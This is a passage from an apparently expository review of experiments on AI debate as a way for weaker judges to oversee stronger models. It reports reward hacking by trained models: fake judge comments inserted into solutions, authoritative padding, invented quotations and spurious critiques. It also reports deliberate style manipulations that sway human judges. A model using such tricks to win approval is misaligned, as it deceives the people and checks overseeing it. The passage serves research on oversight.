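Judges were also better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. If anything, they were too cautious in debates, whereas judges in the 2023 study were overconfident when nearly certain. The interface may have contributed to this difference, because it didn't accept a confidence above 95%.

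Khan and colleagues then tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy, this time using only AI judges, so the results are indirect evidence about people. They built 20 debaters from four language models and ranked them by how often they won over the judge. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters, whereas in consultancy it was less accurate with the more persuasive consultants. The 2023 results with human judges were similar. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, but those changes were too small to be statistically reliable.

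All the models in this experiment had RLHF training, which tends to make them poor at defending falsehoods. When assigned the wrong answer, they often conceded until the researchers adjusted the instructions and the choice of wrong answers. Some of the advantage of arguing for the truth may come from this training, and a model that was good at lying might not show that advantage.

### Why the later experiments succeeded

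The table compares the human results. It excludes abstentions from the two-turn experiment, and in the first two rows it counts judges who saw extracts but no arguments as having no arguments.

| Experiment | Access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, 2022 | 90 seconds | 73% | not tested | 72% |
| Two turns, 2022 | 5 minutes | 81% | not tested | 78% |
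| Human debaters, 2023 | none | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | none | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, 2024 | none | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for succeeding where the 2022 experiments failed. Their debates could always go on for another round, which discouraged lying; their judges could ask questions; and their judges couldn't look at the story. Khan and colleagues' results count against the first two, because the debates in that study had a fixed length and questions from the judge didn't help. Choosing better judges can't be the whole explanation, since the two-turn experiment had already dropped the weaker half of its judges.

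The most likely cause is therefore that the story was hidden from the judges. A judge with five minutes to search the text can find much of what the debaters would have quoted, and may learn little from them. This is an inference, because none of the experiments varied access to the story while keeping the judges, questions and debaters the same.

It also isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from arguments and how much from quotations. In the one-turn experiment, extracts helped people and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues found something similar with an AI judge, which was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different story and the judge can't check it. Testing human judges on verified quotations alone would show whether the arguments contribute anything, but the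 hidden-story experiments didn't include that condition.

Judges may benefit more from hearing both sides than from hearing the sides rebut each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer. An AI judge answered 82.5% of the easier questions correctly with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On the harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. If people behave similarly, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from hearing the second side's case, and rebuttals add a few points at most.

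### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call the hidden story an artificial limit on the judge. They tested debate on nine sets of questions, only three of which had a text hidden from the judge. In the other six, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AI models, mostly weaker than the debaters, so the study is only indirect evidence about human judges.

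Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. When the text was hidden, debate clearly helped compared with a judge answering alone, but it did no better than showing the judge the text. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues think the judges' training may be partly responsible, because language models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. People might not have this handicap, and the researchers recommend repeating the comparison with human judges.

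They also let the AI consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge then believed the consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. If the consultant picks the right answer 80% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers in either case, 80% of the accepted answers are right, the same share as with no judge. With an opponent present, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

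*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps if no information is hidden from the judge. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it would reject. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid.

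Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 75% accurate and catches no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. To get a score for rejecting wrong solutions, they take the share of rejected solutions that are wrong and the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, and combine them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{first share} \times \text{second share}}{\text{first share} + \text{second share}}$$

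Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. A judge who accepts every solution scores 0.86 on the first and 0 on the second, so their macro-F1 is 0.43.

The study tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points on three pairs, though one of these gains fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate had no measurable effect on the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Adding a second consultant who also argued for a solution didn't produce this gain on the programming tasks.

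In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking when a critic took part. One of these judges verified solutions itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 16% to 31% in debate, where it otherwise just summarised the two sides' arguments.

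In each pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show which one matters, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. The judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge gained roughly what it would have gained by copying the critic. Copying is fine as long as the critic is sincere. But in the experiments with stories, one side was always told to mislead, and a judge who copied that side would be wrong every time.

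The first critique produced all of the gain. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. AI judges in the other studies also mostly gained nothing from longer debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an exception. During training, extra rounds helped a weakened AI judge more than they helped a stronger one. The researchers had weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. A person who can't solve the problem alone may be more like the weakened judge, so dropping rebuttals from debates with human judges would be premature.

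Among tests with human judges, the 2022 experiments come closest to giving the judge all the information the debaters have, and they found no benefit. Elasky and colleagues' conditions suggest that, to help, a critic would have to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, which is plausible for a strong AI system. It would also have to say something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail, which Wen and colleagues' student raters lacked. The judge would then have to do the checking, and some of the crowdworkers in 2022 ignored the arguments altogether.

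### Who the successful judges were

The high scores come from selected judges with a lot of practice. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. The judges then worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers refined the set-up. In the 2023 study, most judges were competitive debaters who had also served as debaters in the experiment, and they learned the right answer after every session. An ordinary contractor might do considerably worse.

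Practice alone seems to have a small effect. In the one-turn experiment, crowdworkers improved by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. They learned after each answer whether it was right but, unlike the 2023 judges, did not attend discussions of their mistakes.

Judges also differed a good deal in accuracy. The two best in the 2023 study were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, because judges singled out for high scores tend to have been lucky as well as skilled. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that tries to separate the two. It estimates that a judge one standard deviation above average gets about 90% of human debates right, and a judge one standard deviation below gets 79%. When judges question a GPT-4 consultant instead,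 the corresponding estimates are 97% and 52%, although these rest on only 76 sessions. If these estimates are roughly right, choosing good judges matters much more when there is no opponent to expose a lie.

The two positive human results each come from about 20 judges. The 953 judgements in Khan and colleagues' final test all concerned the same 47 questions, so debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy amounts to about five questions. Both studies used short science fiction stories, and few judges had any opinion about the answer beforehand. In the 2023 study, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People judging a debate about medicine or politics would rarely start so close to even.

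## Debate when the judge has prior beliefs or is swayed by style

A judge can have a prior belief without being biased. Suppose two judges follow a debate about whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and the evidence they hear is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A judge who starts at 50% should end at 80%, and one who starts at 10% should end at 31%. Both have updated correctly. The sceptical judge shows confirmation bias if they also discount the evidence because it is unwelcome. For example, if they treated it as only twice as likely if the claim is true, they would end at 18%.

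Style sways a judge if the same evidence, in different words or a different order, would have led to a different verdict. A skilled opponent may be a better defence against style than against prior belief, because debaters can copy each other's style but can't choose what the judge believed before the debate.

### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured judges' beliefs before each debate, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. Its judges, selected from 650 candidates on Prolific, were 34 people with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

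OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, using relevant sources. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. Before and after the session, judges said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. In the table, a positive change in confidence means judges moved towards the truth on average.

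| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +15.3 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −12.6 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +14.6 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +6.9 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues say that mainstream judges benefited most, because they were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But about half of that gap comes from consultancy lowering these judges' accuracy. They went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates, but went from wrong to right about equally often with either protocol, in about 15% of sessions.

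For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2 in the text). A figure caption gives p < 0.01, but that does not fit the number of sessions. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A judge who is always fully confident and right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, so their confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than saying 50% every time. They were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence.

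Strong beliefs were harder to correct. Among judges who started out wrong, debate changed the minds of 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those who were at least 70% sure. A single consultant changed the minds of 41.9% of the most confident group, but the difference from debate was not significant.

The experiment is a weaker test of prior belief than its design suggests. Before hearing any argument, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general outlook evidently did little to mislead them about these claims. Someone who believes that masks work can also wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Few judges seem to have been deeply attached to their answers. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but when a consultant argued against a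 judge's initial answer, the judge switched to the consultant's side about 60% of the time.

In the final version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The overall advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate was probably smaller.

### AI judges given human beliefs

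Rahman and colleagues also told GPT-4o to judge debates using personas copied from the human judges, including their age, education, political outlook and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right in 69.8% of debates, and the human judges were right in 70.1%.

These results are at most indirect evidence about people, and the personas didn't make the AI judge more like them. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts on 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. If the human and AI judges made errors independently, their accuracy rates would lead them to agree on about 61% of debates with a persona and 58% without one. Actual agreement exceeded those levels by about 5 percentage points with a persona and 10 without one, so the persona judges resembled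 people less once accuracy is accounted for. A developer could not rely on them to predict the votes of sceptical people.

### When the adviser is usually right

In practice, people often know that an AI system is right more than half the time, and may come to trust it too much. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges who knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

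Recchia and colleagues began by reanalyzing data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which had reported that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the chatbot alone. People who got a factual exam question right had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who asked it nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot.

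People who answer the questions they know and copy the chatbot on the rest can beat the chatbot without detecting any of its mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the chatbot gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets those 40 right, plus 42 of the 60 copied answers, for a total of 82, compared with the chatbot's 70. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have asked the chatbot more about the questions they found hard. The pattern didn't appear in questions about long stories, where outside knowledge is of little use.

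For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

People who had not read the two arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model's 75%. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time. Compared with the first group, they moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this last comparison.

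Few people in either group caught GPT-3.5's mistakes. They chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it had originally been wrong. In 20 of those 72, it gave them the correct answer this time, and in another 40, they found contradictions in its replies or combined several replies to work out the answer.

The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check the answers. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 UK freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to be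 useful.

Ten more people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw only GPT-4's answer. The smaller spread suggests that most people in that group adopted GPT-4's answers and so scored close to its 75% accuracy. The two best of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

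After doing their research, people had more confidence in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. This could occur, for example, on a question about which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in a single word. Someone who looks up the words for "at the funeral" may find that GPT-4 translated them correctly and trust its answer more. But both sentences contain those words, so the check gives no reason to prefer either.

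Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. Alternatively, GPT-4 may get questions wrong when the material online is misleading, and careful people with no prior belief might make the same mistake. Separating the two explanations would require comparing confidence in the same wrong answers between people who saw GPT-4's answer before their research and people who did not. The group of ten is too small for a good comparison.

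### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Rahman and colleagues found a 10-point advantage from hearing both sides, while Recchia and colleagues found no reliable overall advantage. The difference could largely come from how often the adviser was right. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges ended up on the consultant's side 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a consultant who was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would have been

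$$0.75 \times 84\% + 0.25 \times 37\% \approx 72\%$$

which is slightly above the 70% they scored with debate. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably have trusted it more, bringing them closer to 75%.

Debate could still be the better check on mistakes. If judges are equally accurate on true and false claims, the COVID-19 results imply that they would reject 70% of an AI system's wrong answers after a debate, compared with 37% after consultancy. They would also reject 30% of its right answers instead of 16%. A developer who mainly fears undetected errors might still prefer debate, even though overall accuracy would be slightly lower. Recchia and colleagues likewise found that two-sided arguments helped only where the model was wrong.

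The studies also differed in that Recchia and colleagues' participants read only one argument for each side, without rebuttals, from an older model. Recchia and colleagues point out that they did not test debates with several turns and that their results provide little evidence about better-designed protocols.

### Changing how one side argues

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of style on judges by rewriting one side of a debate. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most strongly. The debaters took turns to set the scene, make their case and reply to each other. The judges had not read the story, and the debaters were told not to invent facts.

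Liu and colleagues made four unmanipulated debates, one per story, and 64 in which one side used one of four manipulations. They applied each manipulation equally often to the debater accusing the culprit and the debater accusing the innocent suspect, which let them separate the effect of a manipulation from the advantage of being right.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side |
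|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Rearranged the facts to exploit first impressions | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |

The analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. Liu and colleagues assumed that a manipulation adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to the log-odds of choosing the side that uses it. They reported the average shift in probability as

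$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the log-odds of choosing the first speaker without any manipulation, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The shift was 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, the manipulated side would win about 58.6% of the time.

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the data can't show whether one works better than another. The verbosity result also isn't purely about style, because judges may be right to give an extra reason some weight. All the debates came from four stories, and the interval doesn't account for how results might differ with other stories.

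### What the pre-selection does to the estimate

Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI judges. They kept a debate if at least one AI judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated and tested a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Unscreened jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect on people, if what sways AI judges also tends to sway people.

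However, the filter may not have been very selective. Suppose a rewritten debate has no real effect, but each of the six AI judges independently has a 10% chance of switching towards the manipulated side and a 10% chance of switching away. The chance that at least one switches towards it and none away is $0.9^6 - 0.8^6$, or about 27%, so many ineffective manipulations would pass within a few attempts. The human results would then be closer to the effect of unselected manipulations.

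A debater trained on human verdicts could exceed this estimate, because it could learn from thousands of debates which style works on people. Liu and colleagues filtered only for success with AI judges. They told the debaters which tricks to use, so their experiment doesn't show whether training would produce such tricks.

### How often the judges were right

The judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial effect of speaking order. But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. Four stories are too few to separate the two explanations.

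The two figures average about 52%, so these debates hardly helped judges find the culprit. Style has the largest effect when judges are this uncertain. If 90% of judges would otherwise have chosen the same side, the same $\beta$ would shift the vote by only about 3 points. Manipulation is therefore most dangerous on questions where honest arguments have only a small advantage. If the honest side would normally win 55% of debates, manipulation of this strength by the other side would reduce that to about 46%.

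After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but judges who had already voted against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but they didn't test whether this improves accuracy. The judges who focused on physical evidence may have been more careful, or may have read debates where it was more informative.

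### How persuasive AI systems can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, University of Oxford and AISI) provides the best measure of the persuasive skill a judge might face. In three of its four experiments, people chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them of a position on UK policy. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

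The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. These debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After more practice and coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

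Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI systems restricted to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

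False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a bad sign for any protocol that relies on judges to notice falsehoods by themselves.

The effect of talking to an AI system also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. This fading offers little protection in training, where the judge gives a verdict right after the debate.

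These experiments measured changes of opinion on policy questions without a correct answer, so they do not show how many factual errors an AI persuader would cause. Each person also heard from only one side, which makes the setting more like consultancy than debate.

### Whether an equally skilled opponent cancels the effect

To keep the comparison controlled, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. A real opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or explained that the technical language added nothing. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures the effect of style when the opponent doesn't respond to it.

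An opponent could also adopt the same style. In Liu and colleagues' formula, two equally strong manipulations would cancel out, and judges would be as accurate as they were without either. This is an assumption, because the researchers did not test debates in which both sides used a manipulation. Two padded, jargon-filled speeches could instead make the evidence hard to find, giving neither side an advantage but leaving the judge closer to guessing.

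Some evidence suggests that the correct side keeps an advantage when both debaters are equally capable. Human judges of the COVID-19 debates became more accurate even though GPT-4o argued both sides. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those judges were AI models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. Neither experiment separated persuasive style from better use of evidence.

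A dishonest debater may have an advantage over an equally skilled honest one, because a false claim can take one sentence to make and a paragraph to refute. A word limit would stop the liar from winning by volume, but it would also restrict the refutation. Winning by volume is a practical concern because Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may reward the number of claims without noticing which are false.

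Arguments of equal weight don't change a judge's prior belief, so a judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer will still choose it. To bring that judge to 50%, the honest side must present evidence that is nine times as likely if its answer is right as if that answer is wrong. The evidence must be even stronger if the judge also discounts unwelcome evidence.

Developers can avoid creating one kind of prior belief by not telling judges which answer the AI system favours. Recchia and colleagues warn that judges may guess it anyway, especially when they are judging whether the system itself is safe and already think highly of it. Hiding the answer also wouldn't change what judges already believe about masks or the climate.

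## Training debaters against a fallible judge

In the experiments with human judges described so far, the AI debaters never learned from the verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters on the verdicts, which would lead each debater to do more of whatever had won before. A judge who does well on a fixed set of debates may therefore do much worse on the debates that training produces.

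All the training experiments below use AI judges, because training needs more verdicts than people can give. Each training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) took 76,800 verdicts. At 11 minutes each, the time a judge spent on one of the COVID-19 debates, one person would need about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, to give that many verdicts.

The results are only indirect evidence about people. The basic mechanism should carry over, since reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common whoever gives the reward, but the particular tricks may not. For example, some AI judges accept a lone curly bracket as the answer to a mathematics problem, which no person would do. People can also grow suspicious of a trick they have seen repeatedly, whereas researchers usually keep an AI judge frozen, meaning that it doesn't learn during training. However,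 in most debates a model would stand in for human judges, and it too would be frozen until somebody retrained it.

### Which errors training finds first

Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge supplying the reward. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer, such as the words "Thought process:" and nothing else, and how often the judge accepted each kind as correct. For each kind, multiplying the two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewards per step.

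Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The more common trick should spread sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the other. In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the first to do so had the highest product of frequency and success rate against the judge, but it had the highest success rate in only six.

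The model almost never produced these answers on its own (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers planted them through earlier training. Without that planting, no trick spread within 300 steps. Confident wording and padding don't need to be planted, because AI systems routinely write that way. If human judges can be exploited in the same way, training could reinforce these habits well before it reinforces rarer answers that fool judges more reliably.

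Tricks spread only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. On a hard problem, an answer that uses the trick may be the only one the judge accepts, in which case the algorithm reinforces it strongly. This is a bad sign for debate, because developers want to use debate on hard questions.

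### Self-play on hidden stories

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear success with trained debaters. An attempt at Anthropic the year before had not made judges significantly more accurate. In the new experiment, copies of a small Llama 3 model debated each other, a method called self-play, on questions about stories the judge could not see. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from experiments in 2023 and 2024, which makes it a closer stand-in for people than most AI judges.

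Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Similar training increased how often a consultant persuaded the judge from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant seems to have quoted less, and almost everything it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. The researchers then tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned what convinced one particular judge. An opponent makes this less effective, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

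The training was fairly light, with two rounds on 1,252 questions, and the debaters could always cite verified quotations. The experiment doesn't show what happens when training continues for much longer and the judge has to follow an argument instead of looking at evidence.

### Debate as a defence against judge hacking

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, comes closer to that situation. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. One model, the generator, solves a competition-style math problem. A critic reads the solution and argues against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

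A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers knew all the answers but used them only to measure the results.

One experiment compared debate with a baseline that had no critic. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to skip steps, write in an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as though they came from the judge or an opponent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge checked the mathematics less and less carefully.

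With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. A model trained directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The percentage sounds more precise than it is. The paper's intervals imply a margin of about 1.4 points either way on the two-point gain, so the recovered share could be anything from roughly 15% to 75%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the paper treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent and its 77.3% comes from a single run.

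The lasting accuracy matters more than the two points because a developer without known answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. A method whose accuracy levels off is therefore much safer to use than one whose accuracy collapses.

Two simpler remedies failed. The first showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, as in preference labelling. In a preliminary test, the generator learned to fool this judge faster than it fooled a judge that scored one solution at a time, because the first judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The second remedy made the generator write short numbered steps, which lowered its accuracy and didn't prevent the hacking.

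The researchers also tried instructing the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and announced catastrophic flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

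The word limit counters this judge's bias toward long replies, though it leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. It would not help against a critic that learned to make short false claims. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the generator had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Giving the generator a chance to reply restored accuracy to nearly its level with the stronger judge, although the generator began using capitals and making accusations.

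Persuading the judge of the truth was surprisingly hard. In a separate experiment, the researchers used known answers to train only the critic. It improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The critic's ability was evidently not the main obstacle, because it learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that instead. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

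The paper compares its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Their generator became more accurate, while their critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve from the start, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind researchers think this limit was meant to leave room for improvement. The two studies also differ in several other ways, so it is uncertain why their outcomes differed.

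A generator can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and spurious critiques lower these rates to 30% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. But the judge still accepts right solutions far more often than wrong ones, so training still favours correct work. The judge's lower accuracy may be acceptable if developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic after training, as the DeepMind team intends. It would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to read the debate to decide whether to trust the answer.

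Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) approximated training by generating many solutions and keeping those the judge liked best. On a set of programming problems, this raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most persuasive critiques added almost nothing. The DeepMind team, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

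Arcadia's main experiment covered only 28 questions, and choosing among up to 20 solutions applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run. A fixed critic may be good enough until the generator learns what that critic misses. Arcadia suggests a trained critic might start to help at that point.

### Whether a better judge is enough

A judge's vulnerability may depend on its own ability or on how it compares with the system it judges. If only the comparison matters, any improvement in human judges would lose its value as AI systems improved. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this with 12 pairings of a small language model and a frozen AI judge. The model solved school-level word problems rather than debating, and the judge said whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one.

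The table shows results for the larger of the two models Wang trained, before and after 150 training steps, with three judges from the same family. The last row is a control in which the reward came from known answers.

| Source of reward | Judge's approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
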